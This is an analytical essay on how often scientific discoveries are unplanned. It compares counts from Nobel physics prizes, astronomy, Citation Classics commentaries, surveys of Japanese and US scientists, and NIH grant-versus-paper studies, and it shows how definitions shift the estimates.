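In 2012 the philosopher Paul Thagard analysed 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions to test whether creative ideas are always combinations of existing ones, and found that all 200 were. Simonton (2021) reports in *Scientific Creativity* that about 25 per cent of the discoveries relied on chance in some significant way. On a list of 100, that figure differs from Krauss's by only eight cases, and two coders could disagree on that many because "relied on chance in some significant way" is a loose criterion.

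The psychologist Simonton defines serendipitous discovery more exactly, by rating an idea on three scales from 0 to 1: p is how likely the scientist was at the outset to come up with it, u is how useful it turned out to be, and v is how far the scientist knew in advance that it would be useful. The creativity of the idea is c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v). In a major serendipitous discovery, p and v are exactly zero and u is close to one. Whether the scientist was looking for the result makes little difference, so Archimedes, who was trying to solve the problem of the gold crown, qualifies along with Fleming.

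Simonton sets p at zero for penicillin because Fleming would never have contaminated a plate on purpose, and v at zero because nobody knew that moulds could kill bacteria. But neither would be zero under Root-Bernstein's lysozyme account.

### Surprises among the physics prizes

In physics, the unplanned share rises above half. In *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025), Schindler, a philosopher of science at Aarhus University, started from the short official statements of what each Nobel Prize in Physics from 1972 to 2024 was for. The 53 prizes gave 71 statements because some honoured two achievements. He kept the 33 that concerned a new kind of thing in nature or a new property of one, and left out 27 about instruments, ten about general contributions to theory and one about modelling.

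The coding rule comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued in 1962 that a discovery involves noticing *that* something exists and understanding *what* it is. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774 but thought it was ordinary air without phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Antoine Lavoisier recognised it as a distinct gas by 1777. Kuhn thought of discoveries like this, in which observation comes before understanding, as surprises. When theory comes first, as with the Higgs boson, the observation is "occasion only for congratulation, not surprise". Schindler found 19 discoveries in which the observation came first and 14 in which the prediction did, so 58 per cent were surprises.

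Schindler then compared this sorting with the Nobel Foundation's press releases and background documents, which describe all 19 of the first group as surprising and 13 of the 14 others as expected. The exception is the quantised Hall effect, in which electrical conductivity changes in steps. Physicists had predicted the steps but not their extreme precision. An independent coder checked the descriptions, and agreement was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that two people read the Nobel documents in the same way, but weaker evidence that the sorting is right. Schindler also relied on those documents to place the difficult cases, so some of the match between them and his sorting is automatic.

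Several of those discoveries had been predicted, but the experimenters did not use the predictions. In 1967 James Bjorken predicted the pattern that later gave the first compelling evidence for quarks. The team that observed it in 1968 did not expect it, and asked Bjorken afterwards to help interpret it. Schindler counts this as a surprise. He also counts the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Theorists had predicted it in the 1940s, but Penzias and Wilson did not know of the prediction when they found it in their antenna noise. The first planet found around a Sun-like star, in 1995, counts as a surprise partly because it was as large as Jupiter but very close to its star. Many astronomers at first attributed the signal to star spots or pulsations.

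A project can study what it set out to study and still get a surprising result. Raymond Davis set out to measure neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, coming from the Sun. He detected far fewer than the models predicted, and Schindler counts the discovery as a surprise. The neutrinos were changing type on the way, and the experiments that confirmed this won the 2015 Nobel Prize, which Schindler counts as predicted. *The Nobel Prizes for Serendipity*, from the US National Center for Science Education, points out that physicists built the Kamioka Observatory in Japan, where part of that work took place, to look for the decay of protons. If discoveries were classified by whether researchers had planned to study the subject, Davis's could therefore count as planned and the 2015 one as unplanned.

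The share of surprises also depends on the 38 achievements Schindler excluded. If all of them were planned, 19 of 71, or 27 per cent, would be surprises, which is close to Thagard's figure and not far from Krauss's. Much of the difference between "one in six" and "more than half" may therefore come from whether a list includes theories and instruments.

The prize years that Schindler lists also suggest that surprises have become less common among prize-winning discoveries. Of the 24 discoveries that won prizes up to 2005, 17 were surprises, compared with two of the nine since then. The contrast is weaker if the list is split at 2000, with 13 of 19 before and six of 14 after. Prize years are also a poor guide to when discoveries happened, because the committee took a median of 20 years to reward a surprising observation and seven to reward the confirmation of a prediction.

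### Planned and unplanned discoveries in astronomy

Norris (2016), in *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data*, cites six studies for the claim that at least half of the major discoveries in astronomy were unexpected. The earliest is Martin Harwit's 1981 book *Cosmic Discovery*. The other five are by Peter Wilkinson, Ken Kellermann and Ron Ekers, who have also written on the subject together, so the six studies are not all independent counts.

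The most specific of these counts is Ekers's list of 17 major discoveries made over about sixty years. Seven came from systematic observations designed to test a hypothesis or to investigate a known type of object. The other ten, or 59 per cent, were unexpected. *The SKA Mid-frequency All-sky Continuum Survey* (2014), an earlier paper by Norris and others, cites the same work by Ekers but gives 18 discoveries, of which 11, or 61 per cent, were unexpected.

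The definition of "unexpected" matters more, and Norris gives two. In his main text, unexpected discoveries include those that astronomers made by observing the sky in an innovative way. In the caption to his chart, an unexpected discovery is a chance result of an experiment with different goals. If a team surveys the sky at a new wavelength just to see what is there and finds a new type of object, the discovery is unexpected under the first definition but not the second, because the team had no different goal. The data come from *The Exploration of the Unknown*, a 2004 paper by Wilkinson and others, which attributes discoveries to greater sensitivity, sharper resolution, new wavelength bands and tests of misguided theories.

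Norris also compares the Hubble Space Telescope's discoveries with its goals. He took the ten greatest, as National Geographic magazine chose them in 2005, and looked for them in the proposal that won the telescope its funding. Only one was there as a key project, a better measurement of how fast the universe is expanding. Individual scientists had planned four more in advance, including measurements of the masses of giant black holes. Norris counts the remaining five as unplanned:

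- dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe
- observations of the comet Shoemaker-Levy, which hit Jupiter in 1994
- the deep fields, very long exposures of small patches of sky
- discs of gas and dust around young stars in Orion
- the galaxies in which gamma-ray bursts occur

Nine of the ten discoveries were therefore missing from the key goals, but only five were unplanned. Norris does not keep these two measures separate. He warns that surveys designed around set questions could miss "the 90% of discoveries that are unexpected", although the unplanned share is 50 per cent in his own table and 59 per cent in the figure he takes from Ekers.

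Even the 50 per cent figure depends on whether plans made after Hubble's launch count. Hubble went into orbit in 1990, so no funding proposal could have mentioned the 1994 comet collision, but astronomers observed it deliberately once they knew it was coming. They also chose and scheduled the deep fields, which Norris describes as motivated by a desire to explore the early universe. He counts the study of the atmospheres of planets around other stars as planned, although nobody found a planet around a Sun-like star until five years after the launch. If plans made after the launch count, the comet and the deep fields should count as planned too, and the unplanned share falls to three in ten.

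The comparison is better evidence about funding proposals. Two of Hubble's three key projects did not make the top ten, but dark energy did, and it was the only discovery on the list to win a Nobel Prize. The astronomer Andrew Fabian, in *Serendipity in Astronomy* (2009), finds it ironic that people remember telescopes mostly for serendipitous discoveries while astronomers put most of their effort into the stated goals. He explains that when a facility costs millions or billions of pounds, the proposal with the most predictable outcomes generally gets funded. Norris still defends stated goals, because a telescope that can meet demanding ones is likely to be good at other things, and because much of astronomy advances by the gradual work they describe.

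| List | Size | What counts as unplanned | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major discoveries, all sciences (*Predictable serendipity*) | Over 750 | A reported serendipitous moment | About 125 | About 17% |
| Thagard's discoveries (Simonton) | 100 | Relied on chance in a significant way | About 25 | About 25% |
| Physics prizes, all achievements (Schindler) | 71 | Observed first, if all others were planned | 19 | 27% |
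| Physics prizes, new things in nature (Schindler) | 33 | Observed first, explained afterwards | 19 | 58% |
| Ekers's astronomical discoveries (Norris) | 17 | Not from a test or a targeted study | 10 | 59% |
| Hubble's top ten (Norris) | 10 | Not planned by anyone in advance | 5 | 50% |
| Hubble's top ten (Norris) | 10 | Not a key project in the proposal | 9 | 90% |

### Why astronomy may run high

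One explanation is that astronomers can't experiment on stars. They can only observe the sky and try to understand what they see, as Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues (2009) emphasise in *The exploration of the unknown*. An experimenter has to decide what to vary, which usually means having a question, whereas an astronomer can point a telescope at something without one.

Another is that new instruments have repeatedly let astronomers observe new parts of the spectrum. For over three centuries after Galileo, they had only visible light. Radio then gave them a range in which the longest wavelengths are more than 100 million times the shortest, and satellites later added X-rays and gamma rays. Expectations based on visible light were often wrong in these ranges.

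Astronomers used radio telescopes to measure each planet's temperature, which they could predict from its distance from the Sun and how much light it reflects. According to Kellermann and colleagues, they found a surprise on every planet except Mars. Venus was near 600°C, Jupiter gave off radiation that was not caused by heat, and Saturn, Uranus and Neptune were warmer than sunlight could make them. Mercury's night side, which they expected to be extremely cold, was close to room temperature. Six of the seven planets therefore produced surprises, on a list that nobody had selected for lucky discoveries. All seven measurements were planned, however, so the share of measurements with an unplanned target would be zero.

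Some discoveries in astronomy also came from military and commercial projects that were not doing astronomy, so they were unplanned in the strictest sense. Karl Jansky found radio waves from the Milky Way in 1933 while tracing interference on transatlantic telephone calls for Bell Laboratories. US satellites watching for secret Soviet nuclear tests discovered gamma-ray bursts.

But Kellermann and colleagues chose their examples to argue for flexible telescopes. A fairer test applies one rule to both astronomy and the rest of physics, and Schindler's list allows a rough version. Nine of its 33 discoveries are clearly astronomical. Five of these count as surprises: pulsars, the microwave background, the solar neutrino shortfall, the accelerating universe and the planet found in 1995. The other four count as predicted: the binary pulsar that gave the first evidence of gravitational waves, the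 detailed form of the microwave background, the direct detection of gravitational waves, and the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Surprises therefore make up 56 per cent of the astronomical discoveries and 58 per cent (14 of 24) of the rest. Nine cases are too few to rule out a real difference, but there is no sign here that astronomy produces more surprises than other physics of the same standing.

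Kellermann and colleagues include the first evidence of gravitational radiation, which came from a binary pulsar, among the discoveries that did not come from testing a theory. In their account, astronomers were timing pulsars to understand how they lose energy when Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor realised that one was orbiting another object, and predicted that its orbit would shrink. The classification can therefore depend on whether one counts the discovery of the orbiting pulsar, which was unplanned, or the shrinking of its orbit, which confirmed a prediction.

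The astrophysicist Avi Loeb concludes from the record that major discoveries can't be predicted but that institutions can make them more likely. He proposes that funding agencies spend a small fraction of their money on centres of excellence with no set goals. His main example, in the World Economic Forum's *Should research always have clear objectives?* (2014), is Bell Laboratories from the 1930s to the 1970s, which he says gave creative physicists complete freedom. He credits this freedom with the foundations of radio astronomy, the transistor, information theory, solar cells and lasers, among other advances.

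Loeb's proposal is modest, but radio astronomy is an awkward example for it. Jansky found the Milky Way's radio waves while working on an assigned problem, telephone interference. When he wanted to pursue them, the laboratory gave him little support because his superiors thought the work was tangential to telephones, and others developed the field. This is a reason to let people in targeted projects pursue what they find, but Loeb's proposal is for research without targets. The other inventions on his list show that a well-funded laboratory was productive. To show that freedom was the cause, he would need to compare it with similar laboratories that had less freedom, or that had as much freedom but achieved little.

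### Whether a discovery that was bound to come counts as planned

Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* argues that serendipitous discoveries in general, like that of X-rays, follow soon after the first use of a powerful new tool, and that others with the same tool could have made them. For example, an improved microscope revealed cells, and a technique called gel diffusion revealed the hepatitis B virus. Krauss concludes that much of what looks like chance results from new instruments, and that deliberately developing more tools could lead to more such discoveries.

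The first part of this argument is weaker than it seems. In *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 book about the same set of discoveries, Krauss writes that every paper reporting a major discovery relied on a new method or tool. If that is true, new tools precede planned discoveries as reliably as unplanned ones, so they can't explain why one in six discoveries included a serendipitous moment and the others did not. The condition is also easy to meet, because *Discovery tools* counts a paper as relying on a new tool if the tool was recently developed and the researchers were applying it to their problem for the first time. And since the list contains only discoveries, it can't show how many new tools led to none. Wilkinson and others, who favour new instruments, warn that access to an unexplored range doesn't guarantee a breakthrough.

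There is better evidence that others would have made the same discoveries. Charles Schisler, a US Air Force officer at a missile-warning radar in Alaska, independently found ten pulsars at around the same time as Jocelyn Bell. He noticed that a signal returned every 23 hours and 56 minutes, the time the Earth takes to turn once relative to the stars, and so could not be a Soviet missile. His work stayed secret for decades. In 1942 Stanley Hey traced apparent jamming of British radar to the Sun, and George Southworth at Bell Laboratories independently detected radio waves from the Sun a few months later.

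Penzias and Wilson found the cosmic microwave background while trying to explain noise in their antenna. In nearby Princeton, Robert Dicke's group was building an instrument to look for this radiation, so it would probably have been found soon anyway. But the tools to find it had existed for much longer. Dicke could have detected it in 1946 with equipment he had built to measure water vapour, according to a colleague of his whom Kellermann and colleagues cite. Andrew McKellar had already found that molecules in space were at 2.3 degrees above absolute zero, but nobody connected this with the predicted radiation. In 1961 a Bell engineer, E. A. Ohm, reported unexplained heat in an antenna. Two Russian scientists looking for the radiation read his paper, but they mistranslated it and attributed the heat to the atmosphere.

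Theory sometimes delayed a discovery after the necessary tool existed. In 1968, reviewers rejected a proposal to look for water molecules in space with a 140-foot telescope because calculations suggested that the signal would be too weak. Another team then found a remarkably strong signal with a dish only six metres across. Astronomers could probably have found it more than twenty years earlier. A tool sets the earliest possible date for a discovery, but these cases suggest that the discovery can come decades later. Krauss estimates that the average gap between tool and discovery has shrunk from 30 years in the 1800s to six years most recently, so the argument that tools determine when discoveries happen is stronger for recent science than for older science.

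In the Nautilus article *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, Pievani objects to the idea that simultaneous discoveries must have been "in the air". He says obscure scientists often see what famous ones miss, because established figures are tied to their own questions and methods. He offers this as a clue, not proof. The pattern fits Jansky, who had no training in astronomy, and Bell, who was a student. But Bell was also the one reading miles of paper charts by hand, so she would have seen the signal first whatever the professors believed.

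A discovery that was bound to come can still be unplanned, because whether it was planned depends on how the people who made it got there. If Dicke's group had been a little faster, the same microwave background radiation would have been a planned discovery. The discovery of the positron in 1932 was similar. Carl Anderson observed it with little guidance from theory, while Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini were finding evidence for it with the help of an equation that predicted it. Anderson published first, so Schindler treats the discovery as one in which observation came first, but acknowledges that it could have gone the other way.

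How inevitable a discovery was affects how much science would have lost without the accident. The microwave background might have been found only a few months later. Gamma-ray bursts could have taken longer to find, because the satellites that detected them were in orbit to monitor weapons tests. A count of unplanned discoveries gives the two the same weight, so it can't show how much accidents speed up science.

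Norris accepts that new instruments bring surprises, but doubts that astronomers will notice them unaided. He was planning a radio survey, EMU, that he expected to detect about 70 million objects, compared with 2.5 million in all earlier radio astronomy. Nobody could look through that much data by eye, as Bell had done. The telescope would also produce about 70 petabytes (70 million gigabytes) of raw data a year, most of which the project could not afford to keep. Norris's team therefore began developing machine-learning software to search for objects that fit no known type. If it finds one, anyone classifying the discovery as planned or unplanned will have to decide whether to go by the planned search or the unexpected object.

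## What scientists say about their own discoveries

Researchers who classify discoveries as planned or unplanned have to rely on what other people wrote about them. The scientists themselves may remember a contaminated dish or an abandoned plan that nobody recorded, so researchers also estimate the unplanned share from scientists' own accounts. Some have counted the accidents that scientists chose to write about, and others have sent out questionnaires. Their estimates of how often serendipity occurs range from 1.5 to 75 per cent.

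### Accidents that authors chose to mention

Current Contents, a weekly guide to new journal articles, used to run a series called Citation Classics, in which scientists described how their heavily cited papers had come about. In 1996 J. M. Campanario became the first to use the series to count cases of serendipity. Campanario read 205 commentaries on papers from the 400 most cited and found that 17 authors, or 8.3 per cent, mentioned some kind of serendipity.

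Foster and Ellis (2014), in *Serendipity and its study*, write that Campanario sorted the cases into goals reached by accident and findings unrelated to the original project. These two groups are much like Roberts's pseudoserendipity and true serendipity. McCay-Peet and Wells (2017), in *Serendipity in the Sciences*, note that a case in either group must involve accident, chance or luck. An author who found something unrelated to the original project through methodical work, and did not think of it as lucky, would therefore probably be missing from the 17.

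In 2012 McBirnie applied a stricter rule to the same series, counting only commentaries in which the author used the word "serendipity" or a variant of it and described a personal experience. Seventy-six qualified, or 1.5 per cent, which implies a total of about 5,000 commentaries. Foster and Ellis compare this with a figure of 2.9 per cent for Campanario, although they give 8.3 per cent earlier in the same article. They do not explain the difference, but 2.9 per cent of Campanario's 205 commentaries is six, which may be the number whose authors used "serendipity" or a variant. If so, about two-thirds of the authors who described a lucky discovery did not use the word.

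McBirnie also studied 50 of the serendipity commentaries more closely. At least as many described reaching a goal by accident as described an unsought finding. About a quarter of the 50 concerned a new method, so accidents can lead to new methods too.

### What an author's silence means

As with the drug histories, if an author doesn't mention chance, that is weak evidence that the work went to plan. Nobody had asked these authors about chance, and some may have forgotten an accident, thought it trivial or preferred to leave it out. Campanario could count only the discoveries whose authors mentioned chance, which were 8.3 per cent. That is the true figure if everyone whose discovery involved chance said so, but if only half of them did, the true figure is 17 per cent.

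Campanario's data give some idea of how often authors leave chance out. The authors explained the accident or hinted at it in only five of the 17 original papers. In the other 12 cases, they mentioned it only later, in the commentary. If authors left accidents out of commentaries at the same rate, the true share would be about 28 per cent. That is probably too high, because authors are freer to tell stories in a commentary, and McBirnie argued that the series encouraged them to highlight serendipity.

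Journal articles can leave out the accident that led to a discovery. In his 1956 article on floppy-eared rabbits, for example, Lewis Thomas wrote only that he had injected the rabbits with papain "for reasons not relevant to the present discussion", as McCay-Peet and Wells point out. Barber and Fox learned about his chance observation from a newspaper.

Campanario suggested several reasons for such omissions. Scientists may not want to admit that an accident led to an honour, and giving chance a large role casts doubt on the need for long academic training. Experimenters also learn to control every variable, so an accident looks like a lapse. Campanario thought that accidents might be more acceptable in purely observational sciences such as astronomy, which could partly explain why astronomers have so many stories about them.

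Foster and Ellis find the low counts curious because well-known scientists have described serendipity as a regular part of research. They cite, for example, the physiologist Walter Cannon, who wrote that he had been lucky in this way several times in nearly five decades of experiments. But that is compatible with a low rate per paper, since if Cannon published even 100 papers, several lucky ones would be only a few per cent of them.

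### The survey behind the 17 per cent

The difference between a rate per career and a rate per discovery also matters for the most quoted questionnaire result. Ross and colleagues report that a 2016 survey of over 3,000 researchers "put the rate at 17%", a figure they took from *Tales of the Unexpected* (2022), a report for the publisher Elsevier by Herbert, Plume and colleagues.

Ross and colleagues do not give the question behind the 17 per cent figure, and its meaning depends on the wording. If researchers estimated how many of their discoveries involved luck, 17 per cent is an estimate of the unplanned share. If 17 per cent of researchers had made at least one lucky discovery, the unplanned share is much smaller. It would be just under 2 per cent if each researcher had made ten discoveries.

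The figure is almost the same as Krauss's one in six, but it does not necessarily confirm it. Krauss coded the histories of major discoveries, while the survey covered researchers in general, few of whom are likely to have made a major discovery.

Second-hand percentages in this field are also often unreliable. In the same passage, Ross and colleagues cite the Auckland drug study for a rate of 33 per cent, which matches none of the study's totals. Herbert herself wrote in Times Higher Education's *How to enhance your chances of serendipitous research discoveries* that some observers attribute up to 50 per cent of scientific discoveries to serendipity. She did not name the observers or mention the 17 per cent.

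### Asking authors about one particular paper

A survey of about 4,400 scientists in Japan and the United States avoids some of these problems, because each respondent answered questions about a single paper. *Knowledge creation process in science* (Nagaoka, Igami and colleagues, 2011) describes the survey, which was run by Hitotsubashi University, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) and Georgia Tech. It covered papers from 2001 to 2006 listed in a large database of journal articles. About a third of the responses concern papers among the 1 per cent most cited in their field, and the rest concern other papers chosen at random. The researchers contacted one author per paper, usually the corresponding author. In Japan 2,081 of 7,652 replied (27 per cent), and in the United States 2,329 of 8,864 (26 per cent).

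Murayama, Nirei and Shimizu analysed the same data in *Management of science, serendipity, and research performance* (2015), and they quote the question in an earlier working paper. Authors had to say whether "the research output found the answers to questions not originally posed", which a note in brackets explained as "in other words, was the research output serendipitous".

This definition comes from the economist Paula Stephan, who was on the research team. She distinguishes unexpected discoveries from accidental ones. Her example is Pasteur, whose discovery of bacteria while trying to solve the French wine industry's problems was unexpected but not an accident. The question is therefore about whether scientists found something they weren't looking for, not whether an accident was involved. Barry Marshall's bacteria grew because of a long Easter weekend, but he would have to answer no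 because he had been looking for them. A team that carried out its plan exactly could answer yes if it also noticed the answer to a second research question, however minor.

In the United States, 49 per cent of scientists with highly cited papers reported serendipity, as did 42 per cent of those with ordinary papers. In Japan the figures were 75 and 65 per cent. Nagaoka and colleagues attribute the gap between the countries mainly to a difference in what the answers covered. American scientists said yes only if the paper's main result answered a new question, while Japanese scientists could also say yes because of one of its other results. A follow-up survey in Japan counted only main results that scientists had recognised as serendipitous during the research, and the figure fell to 40 per cent.

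Japanese respondents also seem to have understood "project" more broadly, which may have added to the gap. Their typical highly cited project took 100 person-months and produced 15 papers, compared with 36 person-months and five papers in the United States. A larger project has more chances to answer a question that nobody had asked at the start.

Only about a quarter of the scientists surveyed replied, which in principle leaves a lot of room for error. Among American scientists with highly cited papers, 28 per cent replied, and 49 per cent of those said yes. The true share could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if everyone else would have said no, to 86 per cent, if everyone else would have said yes. Neither extreme is likely. The questionnaire also covered funding, competitors, team members and patents, so scientists had little reason to reply just because they had a lucky discovery to report.

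The respondents also knew their projects well. More than 80 per cent had taken part in the central work of the project, and about 60 per cent of the Japanese and 80 per cent of the Americans had led its management. But the survey covers published papers, not major discoveries. Even among American respondents with highly cited papers, only 25 per cent ranked their paper in the top 1 per cent of its field.

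### Different questions about the same papers

The same authors answered two other questions that could define an unplanned discovery. They rated how closely the research had followed its original plan, on a five-point scale ending at "quite different than originally planned", and how the main result compared with what they had expected, on a scale ending at "substantially more significant than expected".

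Among highly cited American papers, the research went largely as planned for 39 per cent, and the main result was as expected for 26 per cent. Both were true of only 14 per cent, so 86 per cent departed from expectations in at least one way, and 49 per cent did so in both. However, only 7 per cent of the projects ended up "quite different" from the plan. Depending on the definition, the unplanned share of these papers could be 7, 33, 49 or 86 per cent.

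| Whose account | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Citation Classics authors (McBirnie) | Used the word "serendipity" of their own experience | 1.5% |
| US authors, highly cited papers (Nagaoka and colleagues) | Research process "quite different" from the plan | 7% |
| Citation Classics authors (Campanario) | Mentioned some kind of serendipity | 8.3% |
| Researchers in the 2016 survey (Ross and colleagues) | Serendipitous discovery, question not given | 17% |
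| US authors, highly cited papers | Main result "substantially more significant than expected" | 33% |
| Japanese authors, follow-up survey | Main result answered a new question, recognised during the research | 40% |
| US authors, highly cited papers | Main result answered a question not originally posed | 49% |
| Japanese authors, highly cited papers | Any result answered a question not originally posed | 75% |
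| US authors, highly cited papers | Process or main result not as planned or expected | 86% |

The 33 per cent measures how often results mattered more than expected, which is different from how often the results themselves were unexpected. An author can get the predicted result and then find that it matters more than anyone thought, or get a surprising result that turns out to be minor. The sample also favours pleasant surprises, because a paper among the 1 per cent most cited has probably done better than its authors expected. Among ordinary American papers, 19 per cent of the main results were "substantially more significant than expected".

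Similar caution applies to the finding that projects do better when they depart from their plan. Among highly cited Japanese papers, the result was better than expected in 76 per cent of projects that departed from their plan and 50 per cent of those that kept to it. In the United States the figures were 78 and 63 per cent. Nagaoka and colleagues conclude that uncertainty in the research process is a major factor in good performance, but a survey of published papers misses most of the teams that departed from their plan and failed.

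The kind of project also made some difference. Among ordinary papers, authors most often reported a "quite different" process when the project had aimed both to understand basic principles and to solve a practical problem. They reported it less often when only understanding basic principles was very important. This fits Yaqub's argument that research with a practical target can produce many unplanned findings.

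### Management and serendipity

Murayama and colleagues used the survey to study whether the way a team is run affects how often it makes serendipitous findings. They expected that a leading scientist who also manages the project could easily change its direction, while one with a separate manager would first have to persuade the manager that a strange observation was worth the time.

Murayama and colleagues found that scientists were more likely to report serendipity in projects where the same person led both the research and the management, although this advantage was smaller in larger projects. Projects with separate managers published more papers, especially when they were large. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between serendipity and productivity.

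One weakness is that the same person reported both who managed the project and whether it was serendipitous. A scientist who only carried out the experiments may not know the project's original questions, as the scientist who planned it would, and so may say it was not serendipitous even when the result answers a different question. Some of the difference between the two kinds of project could therefore come from what the respondent knew.

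The finding that serendipity leads to more citations is less secure. A simple comparison showed no significant relation between the two. Murayama and colleagues argue that this is misleading because teams publish an unplanned finding only if they already think it valuable. They therefore used two-stage least squares, which predicts whether a project was serendipitous from other facts about it, and then relates that prediction, instead of the author's answer, to citations. This gave a positive effect. The method assumes that those other facts affect citations only through serendipity, which is hard to establish for facts about how a team works.

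Murayama and colleagues also report that about 55 per cent of respondents obtained their main finding through serendipity. This figure seems to mix the two countries' definitions. It matches the average of the published Japanese and American shares, weighted by number of replies, but the Japanese answers were not limited to main findings. Using the 40 per cent from the Japanese follow-up instead gives a combined figure of about 42 per cent.

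The difference in definitions also complicates comparisons between fields. Murayama and colleagues report shares ranging from 42 per cent in the social sciences to 61 per cent in computer science. The social science figure comes mostly from American respondents, who were given the narrower definition, so part of the gap may reflect the definition rather than the field.

### Inventors and by-products

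Economists have similarly asked patent holders whether their invention was the aim of a project or a by-product, in the PatVal-EU survey in Europe and in a survey by Georgia Tech and Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI). Citing earlier work by Nagaoka and Walsh, Nagaoka and colleagues write that a targeted outcome is often important for inventions, and suggest that uncertainty may matter more in science.

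That may be true, but the difference in wording would be enough to produce different results. Suppose a team sets out to make a coating that protects batteries, succeeds, and finds that the coating also explains why a certain metal rusts. An inventor who patents the coating would call it the aim of the project. A scientist who describes the project in a paper could say that it answered a question not originally posed. The two kinds of survey are comparable only if the answers refer to the same output and a project that met its goal can also count as having produced something unplanned.

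### How memory and storytelling change the answers

Scientists received the questionnaires on average about seven years after submitting their papers. To answer the question about serendipity, they had to remember what they had been trying to find out before they knew the result. Someone who has spent years explaining a finding may come to think of it as the original aim, which would lower the share of discoveries reported as serendipitous. Someone may also remember a detour that felt dramatic at the time as bigger than it was, which would raise the share. Nagaoka and colleagues had no record of the original plans to compare with the answers.

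The immunologist Caetano Reis e Sousa told The Scientist that publications and talks imply a logical path from the first idea to the result, when the work often went differently. His own team was studying how the immune system detects tissue damage, and bred mice without a protein called Gc globulin. The mice resisted tumours, but so did normal mice that shared their cages. The team traced the effect to gut bacteria, which mice pass on by eating each other's droppings. Gc globulin also carries vitamin D in the blood, so the team tried a diet rich in the vitamin and found that it too strengthened resistance to tumours. The title of the resulting paper, *Vitamin D regulates microbiome-dependent cancer immunity*, doesn't mention tissue damage, which the team had set out to study.

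Scientists have long rearranged their results for publication. Michael Faraday told readers of his work on electricity that he had arranged his results to give a concise view of the whole, not in the order he obtained them. A scientist who later relies on such a paper to remember how the work went will remember it as more orderly than it was.

Speeches and interviews tend to give accident more weight. According to Ross and colleagues, Nobel Prize speeches such as Fleming's emphasise its role. By then a scientist's reputation is secure, and admitting to luck does it little harm. In 1847 the historian of science William Whewell complained that people love accident stories because they enjoy the marvellous and want to bring works of genius down to their own level. He also denied that any discovery was due to accident, which goes too far, but he was probably right about why such stories spread.

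Scientists have also become more willing to report luck. McCay-Peet and Wells cite a 2013 review that found biomedical researchers commonly mention serendipitous experiences in their work. If researchers didn't mention them as often in the past, a count of reported accidents would rise even if the number of accidents stayed the same.

A small study suggests that people report fewer lucky finds from memory than when they write them down as they happen. Foster and Ellis describe how Sun and colleagues gave eleven doctoral students a phone app for noting serendipitous experiences. Beforehand, the students estimated that these happened anywhere from a couple of times a week to once every couple of months. In one week they recorded 23, or about two each, which matches the highest estimate. However, these were mostly small events, such as coming across useful information, and the students were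 on the lookout for them.

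## Comparing research proposals with the results

Nagaoka's respondents had to describe their original aims from memory. Grant applications avoid this problem because applicants describe their plans before they have results. The funder keeps the text, so nobody can adjust it later to match the findings. Comparing an application with the papers from the same grant shows where the research departed from the plan.

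The main comparison of research proposals with their results covers more than 90,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Depending on the measure, between 13 and 70 per cent of the resulting papers departed from the topics of their grant.

### The argument over targeted research

The comparison was meant to provide evidence on an argument, begun at the end of the Second World War, about how the US government should fund research in peacetime. During the war the government had paid for medical research on specific military problems, such as mass-producing penicillin and treating malaria. According to *Taking Stock* (Sampat, 2026), Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia wanted more planning from the top, work on applied as well as basic problems, and direct accountability to politicians. In *Science The Endless Frontier*, a report to the president, Bush (1945) wanted universities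 to do the research and scientists to choose their own subjects.

Bush wrote that medical discoveries had often come from "remote and unexpected sources", and that progress against cancer and heart disease would probably come from work on unrelated subjects. He gave no figure for how often this had happened. He also accepted that penicillin had reached the troops in time because the government coordinated its development. His case against planning applied mainly to discovery, and much less to turning a discovery into a medicine.

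The NIH agreed with Bush. In 1946 the first head of its grants programme, Cassius Van Slyke, told scientists that the bypaths of research often lead to more important findings than the main road. Half a century later the NIH's director, the cancer researcher Harold Varmus, resisted calls from Congress to move money towards particular diseases. Varmus (1997) said in *Testimony on Setting Research Priorities at NIH* that "research aimed in one direction frequently provides benefits in an unexpected direction". His laboratory had studied one gene because it can cause cancer in animals, and found that it was essential for normal bone density. His best-known discovery, made with Michael Bishop, was also unexpected. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Basic Science and Congressional Politics*, they had meant only to add detail to what biologists knew about cancer-causing viruses, and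 took several years to realise that they were uncovering the genetic origin of cancer.

Advocates for research on particular diseases took Kilgore's side. During the "War on Cancer" of the 1970s, Mary Lasker and others, frustrated with the NIH, tried to separate the National Cancer Institute from it. Groups concerned with AIDS and breast cancer later persuaded Congress to direct more money to those diseases. Congressman Lawrence Fountain had objected on different grounds in the 1960s, complaining that the NIH let investigators change an approved project without limit once they had the money. Van Slyke thought this freedom led to discoveries, but Fountain considered it poor oversight.

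Sampat (2012), in *Mission-oriented biomedical research at the NIH*, lists belief in the unexpected benefits of research among the reasons the agency has kept the support of both political parties. But in a 2014 draft paper, Sampat wrote that "serendipity is a hypothesis, not a fact". The legal scholar Mark McKenna quotes the remark in a review for the online law journal Jotwell. Sampat and Yaqub later stated the hypothesis more precisely, as the claim that progress against a disease often comes from unplanned research, or unexpectedly from research on a different disease (a spillover).

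Most NIH institutes have a disease or a part of the body in their name, so Sampat began by comparing the institute that funded each grant with the diseases covered in the resulting papers. He found that 50 to 60 per cent of the papers fell outside the institute's main disease area. But an institute's name is only a rough guide to what its researchers planned to study. McKenna points out that some institutes fund basic research that isn't aimed at a particular disease and others cover several diseases, so their researchers could publish papers outside the main disease area while doing exactly what they had proposed.

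### Sorting grants and papers into the same categories

A finer comparison became possible in 2008, when the NIH began assigning each grant to standard categories at the request of Congress. There are now nearly 300 categories, covering diseases such as asthma, fields such as genetics, and broader themes such as prevention. A typical grant is in about six.

The NIH categorises its grants but not the papers that come out of them. For *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024), Aslan, Yaqub, Sampat and colleagues therefore trained a computer program on grant abstracts and the categories the NIH had given them, then ran it on the abstracts of the papers. The program turns each abstract into a list of words, with the most weight on words that are frequent in that abstract but rare in others. For each category, it learns which words count for it and which count against it. It then adds up the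 weights in a new abstract and assigns the category if the total is high enough.

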